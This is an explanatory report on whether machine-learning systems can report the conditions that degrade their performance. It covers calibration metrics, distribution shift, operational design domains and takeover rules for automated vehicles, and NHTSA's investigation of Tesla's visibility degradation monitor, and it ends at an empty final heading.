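# Can AI models report which conditions degrade their own performance?

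## What does it mean for a model to report which conditions degrade it?

A machine-learning model, a program that learns a task from examples, seldom performs equally well in all conditions. A detector that finds pedestrians at noon may miss them on a rainy night, and a language model that answers questions correctly about a two-page letter may get them wrong about a two-hundred-page contract. In January 2019 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, announced a programme to build systems that would report such differences to their users. The programme's manager, Jiangying Zhou, described the aim in DARPA's *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019) as a machine that can report "I do well in these conditions" and add that it has little experience in others.

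Zhou's illustration was a rider choosing between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. One car reports that it can tell a person from an object in such weather with 90% accuracy, based on more than 1,000 attempts. The other reports 99%, based on fewer than 100. An accuracy figure averaged over all weather would not help this rider. The number of attempts also matters, though perhaps less than it seems. If the second car made one mistake in 99 attempts, the usual 95% interval for its true accuracy runs from about 94% to almost 100%, which is still above the first car's 90%. The short record would be a concern if all 99 attempts came from one drizzly evening, because they would be poor evidence of how the car performs in a downpour.

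People want such reports because they can act on them. A rider can take a different car, and a commander can assign a different drone or keep a person watching. DARPA's programme page, *CAML* (Competency-Aware Machine Learning), lists mission planning and deciding how much autonomy to grant among the uses. Field (2019), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, compared the situation to a coach who would rest a player with a sore arm if the player mentioned it.

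A condition here is a describable circumstance in which someone can measure a model's accuracy separately, such as fog, low light, a long context, or a subject area. A condition report is a statement that a given condition lowers the model's performance, ideally including by how much.

### Naming, noticing and sizing

Zhou's example combines three tasks that a system can pass or fail separately. Naming a weak condition in advance requires only a record of past performance. Noticing that the condition has arrived requires current evidence. A car whose manual lists fog as a weak condition may still be unable to tell fog from a dirty lens. Estimating how much performance drops requires measurements taken in that condition. A driver who learns only that fog lowers accuracy does not know whether accuracy falls from 95% to 94% or to 60%. Besides naming weak conditions, DARPA's programme was meant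 to provide real-time alerts when a task moved outside a system's competence, according to Avionics International (2020).

*Can You Do This?* (Frasca, Thielstrom and colleagues, 2020) describes a small version of this kind of reporting, in a robot that discusses its task before, during and after carrying it out. Each action has a list of conditions. For example, the robot may start a dance only with its arms down and its head straight, and it must remain standing throughout. The conditions are listed in advance, and the software checks them while the robot moves. The robot's estimates of its chance of success are weaker. The dance has a success probability of 0.9, which the software updates after each attempt. For an action with no record, the software multiplies the probabilities of the separate steps, and for a basic movement the robot has never tried, it assumes 0.5. A user could easily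 mistake that 0.5 for a measurement.

Who makes the report also matters. A system's designers can write one before anyone uses the system. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a one- or two-page document that breaks down a model's results by group of people, by instrument (such as the camera) and by environment. It notes that face detectors are often less accurate in low light or humid air. The paper's sample card for a smile detector lists lighting and humidity among the factors likely to matter, but gives error rates only by age and gender, because no public set of smile images had labels for the other factors. The EU's AI Act requires designers of high-risk systems to provide instructions that give the expected accuracy and any "known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect it (text reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 13* page).

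A monitor attached to a model can detect current conditions, such as this morning's weather, that a document cannot. *Introspective Perception* (2016) introduced a monitor in which a second learned model takes in the raw sensor data and predicts whether the vision system will fail on it. *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots* (2023) explains that the second model doesn't need to know how the first works internally, so engineers can add one to a system they did not build. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes a monitor of this type that hands control to a human operator when it predicts poor perception. Researchers have not settled how much a monitor gains from access to the main model. The 2016 paper found raw sensor data more useful than the classifier's own uncertainty, while the survey suggests that such monitors might improve with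 access to the main model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes to reach its answer.

The model itself is the remaining candidate. A user can ask a language model how sure it is and get an answer in words or as a percentage. A researcher can also look at the token probability, which is the probability the model assigned to the tokens (words or pieces of words) in its answer. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, call these the explicit and implicit routes to a model's confidence. Both concern one answer at a time, so someone has to average them over many inputs from the same condition to produce a condition report. A user could instead ask the model directly how accurate it is in a given condition, such as fog.

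### Measuring confidence against accuracy

A model's accuracy in a condition is the share of inputs from that condition that it answers correctly. Its overall accuracy is the average across conditions, weighted by how often each one occurs, so it can change when the mix of conditions changes.

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. In the illustration that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, use, 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be right. Formally, P(correct | confidence = p) = p for every p from 0 to 1. Nobody can verify that equation exactly with finite data, so researchers sort predictions into bins of similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps. The result is the expected calibration error (ECE):

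ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m, and n is the total number of predictions. An ECE of zero means that confidence and accuracy match in every bin.

The error-detection AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. It depends only on the order of the confidences. Assigning confidences at random gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

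A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) describes a hypothetical participant who gives 100% confidence to every right answer and 99% to every wrong one. The participant's AUROC is a perfect 1, but they are very overconfident about their errors. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) describes the reverse case, in which a model is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence on every question. Its ECE is close to zero, but its AUROC is 0.5. Real models usually fall between these extremes. Steyvers and Peters show results for GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on multiple-choice questions. Its AUROC was 0.778, and its confidence was higher than its accuracy.

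### An example with clear weather and fog

Suppose a model is 95% accurate in clear weather and 60% accurate in fog, assigns 90% confidence to every prediction, and is tested on 600 clear scenes and 100 foggy ones. It gets 570 of the clear scenes and 60 of the foggy ones right, for a total of 630 out of 700, or exactly 90%. All its predictions fall into a single bin, where confidence and accuracy agree, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero and it is perfectly calibrated.

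Its confidence nonetheless contains no information about fog. Every pair of a right and a wrong answer is a tie, which puts the AUROC at 0.5. The model is underconfident by 5 points in clear weather and overconfident by 30 points in fog, and the two errors cancel only because clear scenes are six times as common. Fog supplies one scene in seven and 40 of the 70 mistakes. When the weather changes, the cancellation fails:

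| Share of foggy scenes | Accuracy | Stated confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 90% | 5 points |
| One in seven | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Half | 77.5% | 90% | 12.5 points |
| All | 60% | 90% | 30 points |

The model is the same in every row. At half fog, its error rate rises from 10% to 22.5%, but its stated confidence stays the same.

Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, survey the theory behind this failure. They note that a predictor that always outputs the average is perfectly calibrated, and that a disease-risk model can be calibrated over a whole population but wrong about patients with a certain medical history, if those patients are few. Multicalibration is a stricter requirement. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) defined it as calibration, within a chosen tolerance, in every one of a family of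 groups. If the groups are clear and foggy scenes, the model above fails. A model that gave 95% confidence in clear weather and 60% in fog would pass. Its ECE would be zero in every row of the table, and its AUROC would be about 0.74 with fog in one scene out of seven. But multicalibration guarantees nothing about a condition that nobody thought to include and that doesn't overlap with any of the chosen groups.

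The 95%-and-60% model also shows that reporting conditions well is different from judging single answers well. It gives every answer in fog the same 60% confidence, so its AUROC within fog is 0.5, and its confidence can't be used to decide which foggy scenes to trust it on.

Measured AUROCs can also differ by condition. Grimbly tested seven models on multiple-choice questions in English and 16 African languages, with language as the condition and token probability as the confidence. The AUROC was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. Part of such a gap may arise because the questions are harder for the models in one condition than in the other. When Grimbly kept only the hardest English questions, enough to lower English accuracy to the African level, the gap almost vanished, but most of it remained in a comparison at equal English difficulty. Servajean and Servajean, writing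 from psychology, also warn that how well anyone can separate their right answers from their wrong ones depends on how well they do the task, and that the AUROC does not correct for this.

### When the mix changes and when the answers change

The increase in foggy scenes from one in seven to one in two is a covariate shift, meaning that the mix of inputs changes but the correct answer for each input stays the same. A pedestrian should be labelled a pedestrian with or without fog. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the example of a classifier that is trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then given only cartoons. Under concept shift, the correct answer for the same input changes, as when doctors revise the diagnostic criteria for a mental illness or a traveller enters a part of the United States that uses a different word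 for soft drinks.

A drop in accuracy can have several causes at once. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) describes a model that predicts employment from census data. The model was trained on data from West Virginia, where it was 70% accurate, but it was 61% accurate in Maryland. The paper's method divides such a drop into three parts. The first comes from a larger share of the kinds of people whose employment the model already predicted poorly, the second from kinds of people who were rare or absent in the training data, and the third from similar people having different chances of being employed.

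Each part affects a condition report differently. If hard cases have only become more common, the old figures for each condition still hold and only their weights need changing, as in the fog table. For kinds of input that were absent before, there are no figures to report. If the relation between input and answer has changed, the old figures may be wrong. Even pure covariate shift can make a figure unreliable when the condition is too coarse. For example, a figure of 60% in fog is a poor guide to next month if the fog thickens.

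Concept shift also limits what a monitor can detect. In the textbook's extreme example, the labels "cat" and "dog" swap while the pictures stay the same, so a monitor that receives only the pictures cannot detect the change. This limit is likely to matter in practice, since *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) cites evidence that concept shift was the main contributor to lost performance across a wide range of real examples.

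### What a good report must do

A good report ranks the conditions correctly. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked language models to predict their own behaviour and scored them by the correlation between predicted and measured rates across conditions. A constant prediction, such as always stating 90%, scores zero. The measured rates are also noisy. An accuracy of 60% on 100 foggy scenes has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so a report of 65% could be right. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how high a perfect predictor could score given the noise, and dropped the cases where the measurements were too noisy to rank the conditions meaningfully.

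It must also get the sizes right, which a correct ranking does not ensure. If the participant who answers with 100% or 99% confidence had the accuracies in the fog example, average confidence would fall from 99.95% in clear weather to 99.6% in fog. The order would be correct, but the drop would be a hundredth of the true one. Blandfort and Pawar measure this kind of error with the average absolute error and the signed bias, which shows whether a model overstates or understates its performance. With clear weather and fog counted equally, the constant 90% report has an average absolute error of 17.5 points and overstates accuracy by an average of 12.5 points.

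The report has to arrive early enough for the user to act on it, and how early depends on the action. A user may need minutes before a trip to choose another car, while a driver may have seconds to take the wheel. In the experiment in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022), people who saw a robot's self-assessment before a short task had fewer task failures. According to the paper, such an assessment can "quickly become stale" in longer or more complex tasks, and people may then unknowingly push the robot past its limits.

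Finally, the report should beat one that someone could write without consulting the model, since almost anyone can guess, for example, that fog is bad for cameras. In Blandfort and Pawar's test of capability by subject, a model's measured results correlated at 0.83 with the average of other models' results. They estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to one model. A model that correctly lists its hard subjects may therefore be repeating what is true of nearly every model. To check for this, Blandfort and Pawar ask the same question about "capable AI agents in general" as a generic control, and test whether the model's answer about itself is more accurate. They use the average of other models' results to gauge how much the models have in common, and do not require a self-report to beat it.

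How much this last test matters depends on the purpose. A rider on a foggy night benefits from a true warning even if it applies to every car. The test becomes decisive when a car has a fault of its own, such as a camera mounted where the wiper does not reach, because a warning based on the average of other cars would miss that fault.

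## How do automated vehicles define the conditions they can handle and detect that they have left them?

Before an automated car goes on sale, engineers define its weak conditions indirectly, by listing the conditions in which the system may drive and ruling out all others. The permitted conditions are called the operational design domain (ODD). SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard usually known as J3016, defines the ODD as the operating conditions for which engineers specifically designed a system. These can include weather, geography, time of day, and traffic or road features that must be present or absent. For example, an ODD might be limited to motorways with a central barrier, in daylight, without heavy rain, at up to 60 km/h.

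A newer version may soon replace the 2021 text. The agenda for a UN working group meeting that starts in The Hague on 7 December 2026 includes an item called "SAE J3016-2026", according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. A change of definition would matter outside SAE because UN regulators drew on the 2021 wording for the new rules described below.

A phrase like "good weather" is too vague to test, so the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a scheme for writing ODDs. *Road Vehicles* (ISO 34503, 2023) arranges conditions in a hierarchy under three headings. Scenery covers what stays in place, such as zones, junctions and the drivable area. Environmental conditions cover weather, airborne particles such as fog and dust, light, and connectivity. Dynamic elements cover other traffic and the automated vehicle itself, including its speed. An engineer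 works down a branch, for example from weather to rainfall to rainfall intensity, and states which values the system accepts.

The standard also distinguishes the ODD from the target operational domain, which is the conditions the vehicle is likely to encounter where its owner uses it. A car designed for dry motorways will often leave its ODD if it is sold in rainy Bergen. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* defines an ODD for each feature rather than for the whole car, so a motorway feature and a parking feature in one vehicle can have different limits.

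### Who must respond at the limit

SAE's levels of automation, which run from 0 to 5, determine who has to act when conditions become unsuitable. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver watches the road throughout and has to notice any problem. At level 3, the driver may look away while the system drives but must take over when the system requests it. At level 4, the system brings the car to safety by itself if nobody takes over. A level 5 system has no ODD limits, since it can drive wherever and whenever a human driver could.

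The difference between levels 2 and 3 determines how much the car has to detect. UN Regulation No. 171, which covers driver assistance, allows for systems that "may not be capable of recognizing certain environmental conditions". The driver is supposed to make up for this. A visibility warning in a level 2 car, such as the one from Tesla's degradation monitor, therefore supports a driver who is already fully responsible. At level 3 the driver may be watching a film, so if the car fails to detect that it has reached a limit, there may be nobody else who notices.

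### The published limits of Mercedes Drive Pilot

Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, a level 3 system for motorways, gained approval in Germany in December 2021. Its top speed there was 60 km/h at first, and Mercedes-Benz raised it to 95 km/h in 2025 for driving in the right-hand lane behind another vehicle. In June 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles issued a permit that allowed the system on certain highways, in daylight, at up to 40 miles per hour (64 km/h). The permit excluded city and county streets, construction zones, flooded roads, heavy rain and heavy fog.

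The last entry on the Californian list excluded any weather found to affect the system's performance. A clock and a speedometer are enough to check the limits on daylight and speed, but this limit depends on how the system itself responds to the weather. A car can stay within it only if something on board, or someone at the company, can detect that performance has dropped.

Under these limits, owners could use the system only in slow daytime traffic and reasonable weather. In January 2026 Mercedes-Benz confirmed that it would launch the revised S-Class, its flagship saloon, without Drive Pilot.

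### From a crossed limit to a stop

The car first has to detect the condition. The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, list conditions that the system must recognise: rain and snow, time of day, light intensity, fog and mist, lane markings, road category and, where relevant, geographical area. With a map and a clock, the car can identify several of these and predict when it will reach a limit, such as the last permitted exit or sunset. It needs sensors to detect rain and fog. Drive Pilot, for example, has a moisture sensor in the wheel housing that detects water thrown up from the road.

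Next, the software decides whether the measurement means the car has crossed a limit. Sensor readings fluctuate, and a car that reacted to every burst of spray from a lorry would keep handing control back. Averaging over a longer period reduces false alarms but delays detection. At 120 km/h, a car that averages its readings over a minute travels two kilometres before the average reflects only the new conditions.

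The car's response then depends on whether a driver is available. The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) governs automated lane keeping at level 3. It calls the takeover request a transition demand and distinguishes planned events from unplanned ones. For a planned event, such as the end of the permitted road, the car must issue the demand early enough to stop before reaching it if the driver does nothing. For an unplanned event, such as sudden heavy rain, the car must issue the demand when it detects the event. The warning must escalate within 4 seconds. An earlier version of the regulation also requires the car to suspend whatever the driver was watching on its "on-board displays".

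If the driver does not respond to the transition demand, the car begins a minimal-risk manoeuvre, usually braking to a standstill with the hazard lights on. The regulation requires the system to keep driving for at least 10 seconds after the demand before it starts this manoeuvre, except after a severe failure. The system then aims to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared.

These figures have a consequence for where engineers can place a limit. The 2023 version of the regulation raised the maximum speed from 60 to 130 km/h, as GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021) records. A car that holds its speed while it waits for the driver, and then brakes at the full 4 metres per second squared, travels this far:

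| Speed | During the 10 seconds | While braking | Total distance | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 202 m | 14 s |
| 95 km/h | 264 m | 87 m | 351 m | 17 s |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m | 19 s |

A car that enters a fog bank at 130 km/h could thus drive for half a kilometre outside its ODD. A sensible design would slow the car earlier, but the system would still have to work for some time after passing the limit. The written limit therefore has to be reached well before the system fails. If fog blinds the cameras at a visibility of 100 metres, the limit has to be set well above 100 metres.

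A vehicle without a driver cannot ask a driver to take over, so the EU rules require it to perform the minimal-risk manoeuvre when it reaches the boundary of its ODD. It must also warn the on-board or remote operator, if there is one. It may set off again only after its own checks or an operator have confirmed that the cause has gone. The rules also require the system to "anticipate exits from the ODD", which is much harder for a sudden downpour than for a boundary on a map.

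### The UN rules of June 2026

Regulation No. 157 covers lane keeping only. On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted general rules for automated driving systems (Gardner, 2026, *UN automated driving regulation*). They apply from level 3 upwards and take two legal forms with the same technical content. UN Regulation No. 185 binds the countries that apply it, which recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template for a second group of countries that includes the United States, Canada and China. Each of these countries decides separately whether to put it into law, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reported that the secretary of the responsible working party expected the rules to enter into force in January 2027.

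The rules divide features into those that need a fallback user, a person who must resume control on request, and those that do not. According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a feature that needs a fallback user must verify that this person is ready before handing over control at the limit of its ODD. If there is no fallback user, or the user does not respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", a safe and controlled state. A clarification that SAE proposed in April 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), specifies that both types of feature must aim to stop in a safe location after leaving the ODD.

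Regulators rely mainly on documents to judge whether a system is safe. The manufacturer submits a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is free of unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts relied more on safety management, safety cases and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

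Papers for an October 2026 meeting, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, show that many questions about the handover were still open, some of them basic. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council argued that the text does not clearly define when a system-initiated handover begins. They proposed that an advance notice to the driver should not count as its start, and that a car without enough time for a handover should go straight to the mitigated risk condition. A British paper set out three ways for a vehicle with no fallback user to record what happens after it leaves its ODD. Those records matter for condition reports, because a fleet that logged each exit with its cause would show its makers which of the conditions they had excluded the vehicles meet most often.

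China published its own binding standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July, and it takes effect for new vehicle types in July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The standard likewise requires a level 3 car to perform a minimum-risk manoeuvre if the fallback user does not take over.

### Measuring the weather and measuring perception

A degradation monitor can measure the conditions, by estimating rainfall or visibility range and comparing the result with the written limit, or it can estimate how well perception is working, whatever the weather. The two methods can disagree. In light fog on an empty, well-marked road, a monitor that measures conditions may raise an alarm even though the detector finds everything. On a clear evening with a low sun and a smear on the lens, the detector may miss a cyclist even though rainfall and visibility are well within their limits.

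EU rules already require the system to recognise ODD conditions and, under a separate heading, to "evaluate its ability to fulfil the entire" driving task. The second duty appears among the provisions on faults, however, and a camera in dense fog is not faulty. Regulation No. 157 addresses this case more directly. It sets a minimum distance at which the sensors must detect objects ahead, 46 metres at speeds up to 60 km/h, and requires a strategy for weather that reduces detection distance, such as slowing down or returning control to the driver. Detection distance depends on both the fog and the sensor, so it tracks performance better than visibility alone.

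Researchers have built monitors that estimate performance directly. Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2019), in *Did You Miss the Sign?*, trained a second network to use a traffic-sign detector's activations to raise an alarm when the detector had missed a sign. They tested it on one Belgian and one German collection of road images. At a setting that caught 80% of the missed signs, about 90% of its alarms were correct, which works out to about 9 false alarms for every 100 missed signs.

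That is a good result, but the share of alarms that are correct falls as the detector improves and fails less often. Suppose that misses and non-misses were equally common in the test, so that the 9 false alarms came from 100 cases in which nothing was wrong. On a road where the detector fails in 1 case out of 100, the same monitor would catch 8 of the 10 failures in 1,000 cases and raise about 89 false alarms. More than nine alarms in ten would be false, and a driver would soon stop paying attention to them.

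*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Weiss and colleagues, 2020) describes SelfOracle, a monitor that predicts driving failures from how unfamiliar the camera images are. SelfOracle learns to compress and rebuild images from ordinary driving. It rebuilds unfamiliar images, such as those with heavy snow, less accurately, and a large error triggers an alarm. Engineers set the alarm threshold from the errors on ordinary driving, so they can choose a target rate of false alarms. In a driving simulator, SelfOracle predicted 77% of the cases in which the car left the road or otherwise misbehaved, up to six seconds ahead.

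A six-second warning is long enough to brake from 60 km/h, which takes about four seconds at the deceleration in Regulation No. 157, but too short for the ten-second handover in the same regulation. SelfOracle also measures unfamiliarity, which, like rainfall, is a proxy for failure. A driving model may handle an unfamiliar scene well and fail in an ordinary one. Both experiments are several years old and used older networks, so their figures are more useful for illustrating the trade-off than for estimating what a car sold in 2026 could achieve.

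### Why a written limit is not self-knowledge

A car that stops when the rain gets too heavy is applying a limit that somebody else chose, though it may appear to recognise its own weakness. Under the EU rules, the manufacturer sets the conditions and boundaries of the operational design domain (ODD), and the system has to recognise them. The EU's minimum list of conditions to recognise does not mention glare or dirt on a sensor. Manufacturers can add conditions to the list, but if their engineers never think of low sun or road spray, for example, the car will have no limit for it.

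A second difficulty is that a combination of conditions can be too much for the car even when each is within its own limit. Suppose a sensor detects pedestrians at 150 metres in ideal conditions, and that light rain, dusk and a slightly dirty lens each reduce this distance by a quarter. A car at 95 km/h needs 87 metres to stop gently. Any one of these conditions leaves 112 metres, which is enough, but if the effects multiply, all three together leave only 63 metres.

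Engineers know that ODD conditions can depend on one another, and the new UN rules require the safety case to address these dependencies. A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) would make explicit that dependencies also exist between particular values, such as a certain amount of rain and a certain low level of light. Testing every combination is difficult. Seven conditions with three grades each give 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations, even without varying the traffic. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, complained that the draft rules require manufacturers to address "reasonably foreseeable" situations without specifying how many are sufficient, which it believes creates an infinite test space.

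The third difficulty is that a measured condition is only a proxy for a loss of performance, and the link between them can change. A software update may make a detector better or worse in rain, leaving the old limit needlessly strict or too lax, without changing the rain gauge's reading. A limit also separates permitted rain from forbidden rain without indicating how much accuracy the car loses in either. In terms of the three tasks in Zhou's example of the two self-driving cars, designers name the conditions, sensors detect them, and the size of the loss appears only in the manufacturer's test records, if anyone measured it.

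There is still a strong case for written limits because they are easier to audit. An inspector can spray a test track with a known amount of water and time how long the car takes to request a takeover. Another inspector can repeat the test elsewhere and compare the results. Checking a learned estimate of performance requires a large collection of cases in which perception failed, and a new collection after each update that changes where it fails. The monitor may also miss the same things as the model it monitors, especially if both learned from the same images. Opaque driving software makes auditing even harder. Japan told the October meeting that systems in which a single AI model does the whole driving task raise concerns about reproducibility and about finding the cause of an accident.

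American law strengthens the argument, because federal vehicle standards must use objective, measurable terms. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation cited this requirement when it objected to the comparison with a careful human driver, for which no agreed measurement exists. A limit on rainfall in millimetres per hour would meet the requirement far more easily than a network's estimate that its perception is poor. The Alliance also argued that carmakers have a reason to write precise limits, since a loosely defined ODD increases the testing they have to do.

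Passing the sprinkler test shows only that a car hands over control in heavy rain. To find out how often it misses pedestrians in the lighter rain that its ODD permits, the inspector has to measure detection in that rain. A learned monitor could help when several mild conditions combine without any one exceeding its written limit, as long as the limits still apply when the monitor raises no alarm. Its false alarms would then cause some unnecessary handovers, and its misses would leave the car no worse off than with the written limits alone, provided that nobody relaxed those limits because the monitor was there.

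## What has the US investigation of Tesla's visibility warnings found?

Tesla sells a driver assistance system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers, accelerates and brakes on city streets as well as motorways. It is a level 2 system, so the driver has to keep watching the road. In mid-2021 Tesla began to switch its cars from cameras and radar to cameras alone. As part of this change, it developed a degradation monitor and installed it in new and existing cars through a software update. The monitor is meant to detect when conditions such as glare or fog impair the cameras, and then alert the driver. Since October 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has been investigating whether it does so in time.

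### Nine crashes

The investigation began with four crashes that Tesla had reported under a standing federal order. In each one, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), a Tesla with FSD engaged had entered an area where visibility was reduced by conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the cars hit and killed a pedestrian. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA26002, on 18 March 2026. That is the last step before the agency either closes a case or pushes for a recall, according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026).

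By March 2026 the count had risen to nine crashes, still with one death, and NHTSA had narrowed the suspected problem. In 2024 the agency was asking whether FSD reacted appropriately to reduced visibility, which includes how the car drives. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the NHTSA summary that closed the preliminary evaluation, describes the problem as the monitor failing to detect a degraded state and warn the driver. The agency calls this an alleged defect and has not established that it exists.

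In the crashes that investigators reviewed, the monitor did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, where the monitor either missed the degradation or alerted the driver too late. NHTSA found that in each of these crashes, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. A monitor is most useful when the main system has missed something and the driver may not know. The two failures may have a common cause, since the monitor and the driving software both depend on the cameras, but NHTSA has not published an explanation.

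Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. The crash had happened seven months earlier, on 28 November 2023. Tesla's analysis indicated that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. It would not necessarily have prevented those three, because an earlier alert helps only if the driver responds to it. The estimate may also be too high, because Tesla's engineers already knew about at least one of the crashes when they started on the update.

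The engineering analysis covers the monitor both as Tesla first installed it and as later updated. NHTSA's 2026 opening document estimates that the analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles, up from about 2.4 million in 2024. The figure includes cars with FSD from model years 2016 to 2026, whether or not the monitor has ever failed in them. The agency also planned to examine six more recent incidents that might be related.

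### What the crash count leaves out

The count of nine is probably too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes that happened with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), part of a separate audit, refers to numerous crash reports that Tesla submitted several months or more after the crashes. Senator Markey's office wrote in a letter that Tesla's automated reporting receives no data when a crash destroys the car's communication system, so some of the worst crashes may be missing. NHTSA has few other sources to fill these gaps, and its *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) for the engineering analysis lists no consumer complaints.

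The crash file is also one-sided, because it contains only drives that ended in a crash. If the monitor detected fog and alerted the driver, who took over and avoided a crash, there was nothing to report. Nine late or missing warnings would be a much more serious problem in ten foggy drives than in ten million. The nine crashes show that the monitor doesn't always warn in time, but they can't be used to calculate how often it fails.

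To estimate a crash rate in fog, the agency would need to know how far cars had driven in fog with FSD engaged. In July 2026 it asked Tesla for monthly mileage by driving mode and vehicle model, but not by weather, so even a complete answer would leave the rate in fog unknown.

### What NHTSA asked Tesla to measure

On 2 July 2026 the agency sent Tesla a list of 24 requests, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Many of them concern marketing or internal documents. The technical ones together come close to a specification for a condition report:

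| What a user would need to know | What NHTSA asked Tesla for |
|---|---|
| Which conditions lower performance | The visibility conditions that may reduce FSD's ability to detect objects and project a path |
| Which conditions the monitor recognises | Those in which FSD stays engaged, those in which it hands over to the driver, and how severity affects the choice |
| Which conditions it misses | The visibility conditions that the system cannot recognise |
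| How fast it reacts | The time from an obscurity coming into view to its recognition, from detection to alert, and from alert to disengagement |
| How much performance falls | The greatest distances for detecting and classifying objects, and the accuracy of relative speed, in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare |
| How often the monitor is right | Counts of true and false alarms, and of correct and incorrect silences, with the alarm threshold |

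The third row is the hardest to fill in because a log of the monitor's alerts cannot include the conditions it failed to recognise. Tesla would have to compare the log with independent evidence, such as people's judgements of the recorded video or readings from a visibility meter beside a test track.

In the fifth row, the agency asks for the size of the loss, which a written operating limit leaves out. Detecting an object is different from classifying it. In fog, for example, a camera system might register a dark shape at 120 metres but identify it as a lorry only at 50. The agency also wants Tesla to report the severity of the condition, such as fog density or visibility range, with each figure. If Tesla has no such measurements, it may send comparable test data. If it has neither, it must describe how it expects performance to differ and explain why.

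For the last row, NHTSA names two pieces of software, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", and asks for the size of the training, validation and test sets behind each. With the four counts, the agency could calculate the share of degraded scenes that trigger an alarm, the share of clear scenes that trigger one, and the share of alarms that are correct, then compare the two pieces of software.

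But while the request requires the number of examples of fog, glare and dust in each dataset, it does not require the counts to be split by condition. If most of the scenes were foggy, a monitor that missed most dust could still have a fairly good overall figure.

### How much road a few seconds cover

The public documents do not give the warning time in any of the crashes. "Immediately before" could mean half a second or three seconds, and the difference is large at motorway speed. As an illustration, take a car at 70 mph (113 km/h) approaching a stationary vehicle. It covers 31 metres per second. Assume that the driver needs 1.5 seconds to react to the alert, and then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared:

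| Time to the obstacle when the alert comes | Distance at 70 mph | Speed on reaching the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 31 m | 70 mph |
| 2 seconds | 63 m | 62 mph |
| 3 seconds | 94 m | 40 mph |
| 4 seconds | 125 m | Stops 8 m short |

These figures come from the assumptions above and do not describe any of the nine crashes. An alert one second before impact doesn't help this driver, who is still reacting when the car hits. With two seconds' notice the driver still crashes at 62 mph, but four seconds is enough to avoid the crash. A driver who needs 2.5 seconds to react, perhaps after looking away, would hit the obstacle at 62 mph even with three seconds' notice. If the vehicle ahead is moving, the gap closes more slowly and the driver has more time.

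The delays that the agency asked about also reduce the distance the driver has left to react. If the monitor takes three seconds to recognise a dust cloud and another second to show an alert, the car has travelled 125 metres before the alert appears.

An early alert has a further advantage in fog, because the driver can't see well either. At 70 mph with 60 metres of visibility, a driver who takes over cannot see a stopped car until it is less than two seconds away. The alert is most useful before the fog becomes thick, while there is still time to slow down.

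### Missed degradation and needless alerts

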